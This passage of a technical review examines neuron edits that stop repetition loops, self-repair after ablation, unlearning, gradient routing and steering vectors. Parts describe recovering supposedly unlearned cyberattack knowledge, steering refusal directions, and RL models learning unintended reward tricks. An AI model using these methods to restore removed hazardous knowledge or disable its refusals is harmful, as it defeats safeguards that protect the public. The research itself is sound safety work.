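| Average number of different list items on new prompts | 50.4 | 45.8 |

The edit removed five loops and caused three new ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.73). Fewer outputs reached a natural end, and the lists contained fewer different items. The results on the original prompts alone would have made the edit look perfect.

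A set of 384 outputs provides less evidence than 384 independent outputs would, because outputs from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. In the original set, all of E2B's loops with thinking off came from one prompt. A confidence interval that treats every output as independent will be too narrow, so the interval should be calculated by resampling whole prompts. With six prompts per model, it still can't be very precise. Even if loops became rarer on all four paraphrased prompts for a given model, a two-sided sign test on those prompts would give p = 0.125.

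The new prompts also closely resembled the old ones. Success on them shows that the edit doesn't depend on exact wording, but it gives little evidence of how the edit would affect loops in, say, a long mathematical argument.

### Random edits

Any disturbance might stop a model from looping. To test this, Lazaridis and colleagues made five random edits to each model. Each changed the same number of components, in the same layers and in the same way, as the targeted edit, but left the selected components unchanged.

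The selected edits clearly did better than the random ones in E4B, in E2B without thinking and in 31B with thinking. The unedited E2B with thinking had no loops on the new prompts, so an edit couldn't reduce them. The 26B result is a more serious problem because the test couldn't distinguish the three selected experts from random ones. The drop in loops in 26B is therefore not evidence that those experts are responsible for the looping, even though the router chose them ten times as often during a loop.

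Five random edits are a fairly weak test, because a selected edit that was no better than a random one would still come first about one time in six. In a smaller experiment on LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, a small model from Liquid AI, zeroing 100 selected neurons reduced loops on held-out prompts from four in nine to one in nine, but one of the five random edits did equally well.

### Rankings that changed from one loop to the next

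The neuron ranking came from one looping output per model, or two for 31B, and when the researchers checked other loops, they got different rankings. Across six looping outputs from each model, the layer with the strongest ablation effect never matched the layer originally selected. Even for loops on the same prompt, the correlation between neuron rankings averaged 0.06 in E4B and 0.12 in 31B, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The average overlap between the top 100 neurons was about 10% in E4B and 20% in 31B.

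The formula may be part of the cause. As the probability of the loop token approaches 1, the gradient of its log probability approaches 0, so the scores inside an established loop are calculated from very small numbers.

But similar instability appears in much simpler tasks. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied tasks such as subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small and two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They resampled the prompts 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. This overlap averaged only 0.56.

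Part of the variation comes from real differences between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of connections in GPT-2 exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With gradient estimates, it often exceeded the mean. They recommend reporting how stable a circuit is, and tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling it stable. Better scoring may help somewhat. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes CEAP, whose circuits were at least as stable as those from EAP-IG and about as faithful.

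An unstable ranking can still produce a useful edit if the candidates are tested on full outputs, as they were here. E4B's three neurons worked better than random ones on new prompts, even though another loop would have produced a different ranking. But the instability undermines the stronger claim that these neurons *are* the circuit for looping, and Lazaridis and colleagues don't make that claim.

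### From repeating to endless self-correction

The larger models often reach a 1,536-token limit before they finish thinking, so the researchers gave them about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens on the three prompts most likely to cause trouble. Many outputs that no longer looped still didn't finish. The model kept questioning the same fact and starting over.

The table divides 48 outputs per row by how they ended, and includes a repetition penalty of 1.15 for comparison.

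| Model and setting | Stuck in a loop | Endless self-correction | Ended naturally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31B, unedited | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |
| 31B, unedited with penalty | 13 | 17 | 18 |
| 31B, edited with penalty | 7 | 19 | 20 |
| 26B, unedited | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 26B, unedited with penalty | 13 | 6 | 29 |
| 26B, edited with penalty | 14 | 2 | 32 |

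(In the fourth row, another two outputs looped but then ended.)

The edit alone reduced loops in both models, but it also reduced finished answers. The penalty alone led to more finished answers than the edit alone. Combining them worked best, but in 26B the combination produced only three more finished answers than the penalty alone.

*Circular Reasoning* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. The reasoning models it studied kept returning to the same idea before they began repeating text word for word. An edit that blocks only the word-for-word repetition would leave the earlier circling intact. Lazaridis and colleagues suspect that the models don't know some of the facts, such as the title of a particular episode, and no edit of this kind can supply them. When the team masked the experts in 26B that were active during self-correction, the late loops stopped, but five of eight Pokémon lists,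 which had been fine before, got stuck on "Zapdos". Those experts were probably useful for checking elsewhere.

The smaller models did not have this problem. In the longer runs, loops in E2B fell from 6 in 24 to 1, and those in E4B from 6 to 0.

The 31B edit had another drawback that did not show up in the benchmarks. When the unedited model listed the constellations, it often finished its thinking with an alphabetical check: "W: (none), X: (none), Y: (none), Z: (none)". With 4,000 tokens, it produced the complete list in five of eight runs. The edited model mostly lost this check and completed the list only once. The detector also counted the check as a soft loop, because its four lines are identical once the letters are removed. The researchers spotted these false alarms in the longer runs and corrected for them. Five of the 13 loops that the 31B edit removed from the original test set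 were also soft loops on this prompt. If any were false alarms of the same kind, part of the measured improvement was actually the loss of a useful check.

### Preference training on the same fault

Training can also target the start of a loop. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* describes a method, FTPO, that collects a model's own looping outputs and finds the token where the first repeat begins. It then trains the model to prefer up to 20 plausible alternatives there, and penalises changes to other tokens. In the company's own test, the looping rate of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, fell from 22.9% to 1%. Other developers have adopted the method, and *Jais 3* (2026) reports using it on all six models in a family built around Arabic.

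Lazaridis and colleagues compared FTPO with an edit that inverted 100 neurons in layer 12 of Qwen3.5-4B. They used 400 new prompts and Liquid AI's loop detector, which catches longer repeated passages than their own detector does.

| Qwen3.5-4B | Outputs with loops (of 400) | Original loops removed | Of these, ended naturally | Of these, hit the token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 181 | – | – | – |
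| 100 neurons inverted | 104 | 111 | 57 | 54 |
| FTPO, stopped early | 0 | 181 | 68 | 113 |
| FTPO, full training run | 26 | 165 | 48 | 117 |

The neuron edit removed 111 loops but introduced 34 new ones, while FTPO left none. Liquid AI's recipe uses this kind of detector to pick its training examples, which could favour FTPO. However, FTPO also reduced the count to zero on the other detector, where the neuron edit reduced it from 74 to 42.

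The gap looks much smaller if we count finished answers. Of the outputs that had originally looped, 68 ended naturally after FTPO and 57 after the neuron edit. Most of the loops that FTPO removed became outputs that hit the token limit. Some of these may have been making progress, so hitting the limit isn't always a failure, but FTPO rescued far fewer answers than you would guess from the zero in the table.

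FTPO also needs careful tuning. Without early stopping, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 88% to 15%, whereas it rose to 90% with early stopping and to 95% with the neuron edit. FTPO didn't reduce loops in E4B, which stayed at 18 in 96. The search for training examples found only about 2,000 for E4B, compared with 20,000 for Qwen. E4B was one of the two models in which editing neurons worked best, so neither method is better for every model.

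### Tests for a circuit edit

Testing a claimed repair requires new examples, a matched random control, a check for other errors, and enough different prompts to estimate the uncertainty. Researchers should count correct, finished answers as well as faults, and let the model generate enough tokens for a new fault to appear. If they also claim to have found the mechanism, repeating the search on other examples should turn up the same components.

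An edit should also be worth the extra effort over simpler fixes. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) changed only the rule for choosing the next token and eliminated loops that ran to the token limit in five models. However, the new rule builds on an existing penalty called DRY, which can lower reasoning accuracy by up to 14.2 points, and it matches DRY's accuracy rather than the original model's. Still, it requires no search for neurons and is easy to turn off.

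By these standards, the three-neuron edit in E4B is the best supported. It worked on new prompts, beat random edits with thinking on or off, left the Rust program intact and still worked in longer outputs. The 31B edit reduced loops, and this effect depended on which neurons were chosen, but the edit needs a repetition penalty to avoid leaving more answers unfinished. In E2B, the single-neuron edit failed on new prompts, and the random controls support the two-neuron edit only with thinking off. The evidence for 26B doesn't support a circuit explanation.

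## Why switching off a circuit can fail, and models trained to make it work

When Lazaridis and colleagues switched off the three neurons that did most to promote loops in Gemma 4 E2B, some loops continued, apparently because other neurons could also promote them. This compensation, known as self-repair, is one of several reasons why removing the right component can fail to produce the expected result. Ordinary training does nothing to keep a behaviour in one removable part of the model, so some researchers have started to change how models are trained.

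### Other components compensate

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), an early study of self-repair, ablated the attention layers of a language model one at a time and found that another layer would compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that disables random units during training and so teaches a network to cope without them.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for each attention head in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of ordinary text. They compared two changes:

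$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

$\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit, and $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in that logit. If ablation removes a contribution of 2 but the logit falls by only 0.5, self-repair is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5. Many heads in the later layers showed imperfect self-repair, so ablating them still caused a small but noticeable drop in the logit.

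Self-repair occurred even for heads in the last layer, where no later component can respond. Some self-repair happens because the model rescales its final vector to a standard size before computing the logits. Removing a head often shortens that vector, so the rescaling enlarges what is left. Suppose the right token's logit is 5 and the head supplies 2 of it. Removing the head leaves 3, but if the vector also shrinks by a fifth, the rescaling raises the logit to 3.75.

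Other components can also stop opposing the answer. Some heads lower the score of whatever token the model already favours, so when the heads that promote "Mary" are switched off, these heads suppress it less. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that two such heads explained 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Backup heads instead promote the right answer more strongly.

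*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separated all three effects in GPT-2 XL. With ten heads set to zero, the three effects together restored 0.97 logits, of which backups supplied 0.51. With twenty or more heads off, backups supplied at least twice as much as the released suppression. The same compensation appeared when the heads stayed on but the weights were less precise, so it isn't specific to ablation.

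Backup heads can hide most of the effect of removing other heads. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads contribute most to predicting the correct name in the indirect object task. When Gong, Lu and colleagues removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the model's preference for the correct name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Eight known backup heads had roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held these backups at their original outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57.

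Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, which is what one would expect of an OR gate. To find such backups, Gong and colleagues test every other head twice, before and after removing the main set $S$:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}})$$

Here $z_M$ is the model's logits with the components in $M$ removed, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change, with more weight on tokens the model gives high probability. A backup has a high score because removing it changes the logits much more once $S$ has been removed. This score ranked a true backup above a head that wasn't a backup 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model.

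The evidence beyond this task is weaker. Across four mechanisms, the average rank correlation between the score and the amount of repair a head performed was only 0.12. In eight other models, heads chosen by the score completed a circuit for continuing repeated text better than random heads did, but they beat the next most obvious candidates in only five.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing really wakes up after an ablation. They studied four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. One or two neurons in each model carried 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength $\lambda$ of the signal in those core neurons, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neurons their value for the opposite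 verdict. They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the right verdict:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. If $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −2, the component contributes −1 in the intact model, so it opposes the right verdict. At $\lambda = 0$ it contributes +1. The component follows the same rule in both cases, even though it looks like a backup that has switched on.

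Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The lines also predicted the results at intermediate strengths that Ahmad and colleagues hadn't used to fit them. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. Components whose input weights lined up with the core neurons' output tended to have steeper slopes, so researchers may be able to shortlist likely compensators before ablating anything. These results come from one task and one token position, and Ahmad and colleagues don't know whether they apply to longer text.

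If the rule does hold more widely, a stronger edit will cause more compensation. Going from 1 to −1 will cause twice as much as going from 1 to 0. But it also takes away twice as much of the original signal, so inverting a component should still have about twice the net effect of removing its signal.

Self-repair doesn't always preserve a behaviour. *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (2026) removed a small region of weights selected for coding, and scores on the HumanEval programming problems fell to zero in three base models. The models didn't collapse in general, and removing the same number of other weights had a much weaker effect. However, a program fails if any one part is wrong, so coding scores may be unusually easy to reduce to zero.

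### A zero can be a strong signal

Zero is not a neutral replacement value, and the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use shows how large a false signal it can send. Let $m$ be the midpoint between a neuron's activation on a prompt and on its partner prompt, and let $\Delta$ be the partner's activation minus the prompt's own. Setting the neuron to any value $v$ then corresponds to a signal strength of

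$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. The midpoint is 5, and on the true statement $\Delta$ is −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives $\lambda = -5$. Later layers then receive a "false" signal five times as strong as a false statement would produce, rather than no signal. On the false statement, the same zero gives $\lambda = +5$, which strengthens the correct "false" signal. A researcher who saw the model start answering "false" to everything might wrongly conclude that the neuron was needed only for recognising truths.

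Replacing an activation with an average is safer, since the average over a balanced set of prompts lies near the midpoint. But if the two activations in a pair are close together, $\Delta$ is small, and even a slight distance from the midpoint is a large dose relative to $\Delta$. Only the midpoint removes the distinction without adding anything, and finding it requires a matched partner for every prompt, which is feasible in an experiment but hardly ever in a deployed model.

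### One component, several jobs

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Switching it off to suppress knowledge of hacking would also weaken an answer about the Bible.

This neuron is fairly easy to interpret because its output has one meaning. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The recent evidence that most neurons have one main function doesn't make them safe to remove, because the same function can be useful in unrelated contexts.

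Facts are also spread over many neurons. For 15 of 18 facts, Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model get the fact wrong, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Deactivation can also replace a correct answer with a plausible wrong one. When the researchers intervened on the neurons that recall Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, another Latin American writer, presumably because the remaining neurons still led it to one.

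The problem may get harder as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep active on each token for their loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. More active neurons leave more candidates to check, though they don't necessarily mean more sharing.

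*Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) proves that a trade-off of this kind can arise from training. In its simplified model, two tasks make conflicting demands on one feature, and with probability 4/9 that feature ends up in a head that carries neither task's own features. Before the edit, each task has an error of about $t^2$. Deleting the head removes almost all of task A's error but raises task B's by $3t^2$, to about four times its original level, so the edit would look like a complete success if only task A were measured. These errors would result if task A needed a contribution of 0, task B needed $2t$, and training had settled on $t$.

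### What learned features leave out

Switching off a feature leaves the autoencoder's error term in place, which can be enough to sustain a behaviour. Suppose later layers respond to a harmful topic whenever the residual stream contains more than 1 unit of some direction. On one prompt it contains 10 units, 8 from the feature and 2 from the error term. Switching off the feature removes 8 units, but the remaining 2 still trigger the response. Clamping the feature to a negative value could cancel those 2 units, but the same value would overshoot on a prompt with a smaller error.

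The error term may help explain why switching off features has not been an especially precise way to remove knowledge. A project in MATS, a research programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, found that switching off several features at once could remove knowledge of several topics, but with side effects at least as large as those of an existing training method. The project concluded that either the autoencoders or the way of intervening would have to improve.

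### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that causal tracing, a method for locating where a model stores a fact, gave essentially no guidance on which MLP layer was best to edit when replacing that fact with a new one. Causal tracing adds noise to the name of the subject so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations at one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings back the answer, the fact seems to be stored there.

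Tracing shows where information about the fact is present on its way to the answer. An edit only has to write a new answer somewhere that later layers will read it, and the residual stream has many such places. The finding is about overwriting facts, so it doesn't show that locating a component is useless for switching it off. It does mean that a high score at one layer can't replace a test of the edit itself, as the mismatch in E2B's loops also showed.

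Later work suggests that the robustness of an edit depends on how researchers choose the components to train. *Mechanistic Unlearning* found large differences between localisation methods. Training the components that look up a fact produced edits that held up better, across question formats and against attempts to teach the fact again, than training components chosen by their effect on the output.

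If the edit involves training, it may also change which components matter. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) compared several ways of choosing which parameters to train, and gradient-based methods did best. It argues that gradients partly predict which components will matter after the update, while a circuit describes the model before the update. An ablation with no further training avoids this problem.

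### Knowledge that is hidden, not removed

Sometimes the aim is to delete knowledge, such as how to attack a computer network. The usual approach is unlearning, which trains a model to do badly on that material. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

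Researchers tested 23 publicly available unlearned models on WMDP-cyber, which has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Some of the models chose the right letter only about 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. The Chinese news site ifeng.com reports that 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

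Looking inside the models revealed two ways of hiding an answer. In one, text about cybersecurity triggers a disruption in the model's internal calculation. The methods with the most impressive scores on the normal test worked this way. For two of the methods, the disruption was largely a shift in a single direction. Removing that direction raised the share of questions where the model ranked the right answer first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

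In the other, the answer seems to form in the middle layers, and late layers then suppress it. Training had strengthened neurons that are active on all text by a factor of 3 to 50, and by a factor of hundreds for one method. In several models, returning a few dozen of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their previous state put some of the suppressed answers back in first place.

This is strong evidence against relying on the multiple-choice score. It doesn't show that every method fails, since nine of the 23 models did not pass the ranking test on most questions and may have lost more of the knowledge. Restoring neurons to their old state requires the original model, but an attacker can recover knowledge without it. In 2024, Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then asked about other facts that couldn't be deduced from those.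 Accuracy recovered to 88% of its original level.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) classes two common unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, as erasure rather than hiding. It counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger can recover it without changing the weights, though it acknowledges that a little retraining can bring some of the knowledge back. After unlearning, the paper's internal readout fell to the level expected for facts the model never knew. The disagreement is about evidence as well as definitions, because Shone and Dunlap found answers forming and then disappearing with NPO too. The two groups used different readouts, and one may detect traces that the other misses.

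Rewording the questions exposes much of the same problem. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) studied models that seemed to have forgotten certain facts when questioned in the training wording. On paraphrases, their loss was on average 2.82 nats lower than that of a model that had never learned the facts, a factor of about 17 in probability. Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describes a Microsoft study that varied the questions and also found a gap between how much models appeared to forget and how well they resisted recovery of the information.

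The paraphrase tests are especially relevant to circuit interventions because one of the methods masked weights inside the MLPs. This method and another that edits weights directly made the model forget the facts across different wordings, but they also damaged knowledge it was supposed to keep. Methods that trained the model on a loss mostly suppressed only the wording used in training. So switching parts off may remove knowledge more thoroughly than retraining does, but with more side effects.

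If anyone can download a model's weights and retrain them, it matters a great deal whether an edit removes the cause of a behaviour or only blocks its expression, because retraining could restore a blocked behaviour. The difference hardly matters when fixing a repetition loop, provided the answers improve. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) draws this distinction for feature edits and steering too, since both can reduce what a model expresses without guaranteeing that the information is gone.

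An experiment described in the LessWrong post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* shows that a model's outputs are a poor guide to whether a capability has been removed. The researchers trained two models to copy the outputs of a model that had never learned some capability. One started from weights that already contained the capability, and the other started from random weights. They ended up with the same outputs, but when the researchers tried to teach them the capability, the first relearned it quickly and the second learned it slowly. The post suggests that no efficient method can robustly remove a capability after training, and that the only alternatives are to do real damage to the model or never let it learn the capability.

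### Training knowledge into a removable part

Gradient routing tries to get round this by deciding during training where the model will store something. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) describes the original method, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies each weight's gradient by a number that depends on the example $x$:

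$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j(x)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the training step. If $m_j(x)$ is 1, weight $j$ learns from the example as usual, and if it is 0, the weight doesn't learn from it. Developers can add spare components, let only those learn from the material they may later want to remove, and delete those components after training.

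*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) applies this to language models with a design called GRAM. Each layer has a large core MLP and several small extra ones, one for each sensitive subject. For a chosen set of permitted subjects $P$, the layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \text{core}(x) + \sum_{i\in P} \text{module}_i(x)$$

When the model trains on a virology text, it can use what the core has already learned, but only the virology module's weights change. The label on the training data determines which module is trained, and the operator chooses which modules run. There is no router selecting modules for each token, as there is for the experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

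Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a model with four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Each could be kept or deleted, so one training run produced 16 possible combinations. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as leaving the relevant texts out of the training data, and didn't harm the model's general abilities. This held at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the difference between keeping and deleting a module grew with size.

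Retraining a model to restore the deleted knowledge was also about as hard as teaching it to a model that had never learned it, whereas a small amount of retraining undid a conventional unlearning method. We would expect this if the core had not stored the knowledge. GRAM also sets which modules are active for each batch of training data, so the core can learn to work without them. Removing a module then need not give later layers inputs unlike those they received in training.

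Developers have to choose the subjects and label the data before training, and add the extra neurons. The tests measured text prediction but not performance on practical tasks, which could have worsened unnoticed. Anthropic hasn't used the method in any production model. It warns that some dangerous knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them, which is another form of the shared-component problem.

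A related method, GRAFT, from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), targets behaviour instead of subject knowledge. A model that learns by trial and error to earn a reward can pick up tricks its developers didn't intend. GRAFT gives the model an extra set of weights to absorb the unwanted behaviour as it appears, then discards them. The experiments used models with 8 billion parameters for learning from rewards and 32 billion for learning from examples. The largest model previously trained with gradient routing had 5 billion.

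### Models with fewer connections

Weight-sparse transformers are meant to make every circuit easier to isolate, without anyone deciding in advance what to remove. Gao and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights had to be exactly zero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few places. They tested the models on simple Python tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

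Researchers isolated each circuit by replacing as many components as possible with their average values while keeping the task loss low. The circuits in models trained for this purpose were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same general prediction loss. The circuit for quotation marks needed two MLP neurons and one attention head. It could do the task with the rest of the model switched off, and cutting its few connections made the model fail, so no other part of the model took over the task.

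Making the weights sparser made models of a given size less capable. A sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that edits to the sparse model would carry over, but those results are preliminary. For now, the method is better for showing what a cleanly removable circuit looks like than for producing one in a useful model.

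### Concepts that add directly to the logits

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build labelled controls into a much larger model. Their Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and learns to fill in masked tokens in a text. Between its last layer and its output, they placed a module that divides the model's internal vector into named concepts and a remainder. The logit for a token $y$ is

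$$\ell_y = W_y\cdot\Big(\sum_k c_k e_k + u + \varepsilon\Big)$$

where $e_k$ is the direction for concept $k$, $c_k$ is how strongly the concept is present, $u$ covers concepts without a name, $\varepsilon$ is whatever is left, and $W_y$ is the stored vector for the token. Each concept's contribution is therefore exact. To suppress or amplify a concept, an operator changes $c_k$, with no need to search for a circuit or retrain the model.

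Steerling-8B learned its concepts from labels during training, whereas an autoencoder is used to find concepts in a model after training. Madsen and colleagues built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used software to label over a trillion tokens of training text with them. The concept module takes up 4% of the model's parameters. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller models spanning a thousandfold range of computation, the penalty for including the module was small and didn't grow with computation.

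The design removes only some causes of failure. The only step after the module is the conversion to logits, so no later layer can compensate for a change in $c_k$ when the model predicts that token. However, information about the concept can still reach the output through $u$ and $\varepsilon$, much as it can through an autoencoder's error term. Madsen and colleagues found that larger models routed more of their predictions through the concepts and less through the remainder, which should reduce this problem. The earlier layers also keep all their information about a suppressed concept, so turning it down may change what the model writes without removing that information.

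## Steering vectors: how they are made and where they fail

Steerling-8B's controls have to be built in during training. A steering vector gives similar control over an ordinary model, and making one requires only a set of contrasting examples.

### From contrasting examples to a direction

To make a steering vector for sycophancy, a researcher collects pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair contain the same question and the same wrong opinion, but in $x_i^+$ the assistant agrees with the user and in $x_i^-$ it gives the right answer. The researcher runs the model on all the texts, records the residual stream at one layer $\ell$, and averages the differences:

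$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_\ell(x_i^+) - h_\ell(x_i^-)\big)$$

The question itself mostly cancels out because it is the same in both texts. While the model generates new text, the researcher adds the result to the stream:

$$h'_{\ell,p} = h_{\ell,p} + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

Here $p$ is the token position and $\alpha$ is the coefficient. A positive coefficient should make the model more sycophantic and a negative one less so.

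The average also keeps anything else that regularly accompanies the behaviour. If the sycophantic answer is option A in most of the pairs, the vector will partly mean "choose A".

Many researchers read the activations at the last token of the prompt or of the answer, while others average them over the whole response. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, object to using the answer token because its activations may be distributed differently from those of the prompt. They sort prompts by whether the model already shows the behaviour on them, then compare the activations at the last prompt token between the two groups. But the two groups contain different questions, so the vector could also include a difference in subject matter.

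A difference of means only describes how activations differ when the behaviour occurs. An alternative is to train the vector on the result it should produce. The model's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts only $v$. With next-token prediction, training makes a set of desired responses $y_i$ more likely:

$$\min_v \; -\sum_i \log P_v(y_i \mid x_i)$$

$P_v$ is the probability that the model assigns with the vector added. Preference optimisation needs two responses to each prompt, one that stands up to the user ($y^+$) and one that gives in ($y^-$). It minimises

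$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_v(y^+\mid x)}{P_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{P_v(y^-\mid x)}{P_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $P_0$ is the probability without steering, $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a fixed constant. The loss falls when the vector raises the probability of the first response by a larger factor than that of the second. Comparing two responses discourages the vector from learning things they have in common, such as their length or tone.

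Trained vectors can fit their examples too closely, as those of Stoehr and colleagues did.

### Adding a direction and removing it

To reduce sycophancy, a researcher can use a negative coefficient or project the direction out of the stream:

$$h' = h - \frac{v^\top h}{v^\top v}\,v$$

Suppose $v$ has length 1, and the stream contains 3 units of it on a prompt with a wrong opinion and 0.5 on a neutral prompt. A coefficient of −3 changes these amounts to 0 and −2.5, so it pushes the neutral prompt well past zero. Projection sets both to 0. (As with zero ablation, zero may not be neutral.)

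Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour, and removing it by projection tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The results can differ, as they can for components. If either of two directions can produce sycophancy, like the inputs to an OR gate, adding one will produce it but removing only one won't stop it. If sycophancy needs both directions at once, like an AND gate, removing one will stop it but adding only one may do nothing.

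In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. They counted a success only if the response was still coherent. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough to pass both tests, and using up to five made little difference. Directions extracted in different ways worked about equally well, so a direction can pass both tests without being the only one for the behaviour.

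The result was different when the prompt simply told the model to refuse everything. Even five directions together didn't reliably control this kind of refusal, and the directions for safety refusals didn't cover it either. Sycophancy may have the same problem. Responding to a user's stated opinion and responding to "Are you sure?" partly involve different attention heads, so a vector made from one situation may not work in the other.

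### Choosing the layer and the coefficient

A common rule of thumb is to steer at a middle layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) describes cases where this fails completely. One vector was meant to make Google's Gemma 2 2B answer "Paris" where the right answer was "London". It had no effect when applied at layer 13 of 26, but when applied at layer 22, it made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

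Billa chooses which layer to steer using the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an earlier layer directly to logits. Each layer's score is the share of prompts for which the right answer already has the highest logit. On five kinds of question, such as arithmetic and opposites, steering at the highest-scoring layer was at least 99.6% as effective as steering at the best layer, as long as Billa excluded the final layer. Without that exclusion, the method picked the final layer for geography questions, even though steering at that layer did almost nothing.

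Probe accuracy was a poor guide to which layers could be steered. Trained probes classified the answers with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a probe can nearly always find some boundary between two groups.

The logit lens suits concepts that a single token can express. No single token expresses sycophancy, so for behaviours like this researchers generally try several layers, and they may find that few work. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) report in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that steering typically had a clear effect in only one or a few layers.

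Bigelow and colleagues also worked out how the effect depends on the coefficient. They asked Llama 3.1 8B yes-or-no questions about whether it would say things that fit a certain personality, such as a narcissistic one. Some prompts also contained up to 128 examples of answers in character. If $P$ is the probability of answering in character and $N$ is the number of examples, then on average

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a\alpha + b + \gamma N^{q}$$

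where $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $q$ are constants fitted for each personality. Steering therefore adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the starting point, which gives an S-shaped curve when plotted as a probability. For example, a shift of 2 raises a probability of 5% to 28%, one of 50% to 88%, and one of 95% to only 99%. The formula predicted results at coefficients left out of the fitting with an average correlation of 0.98.

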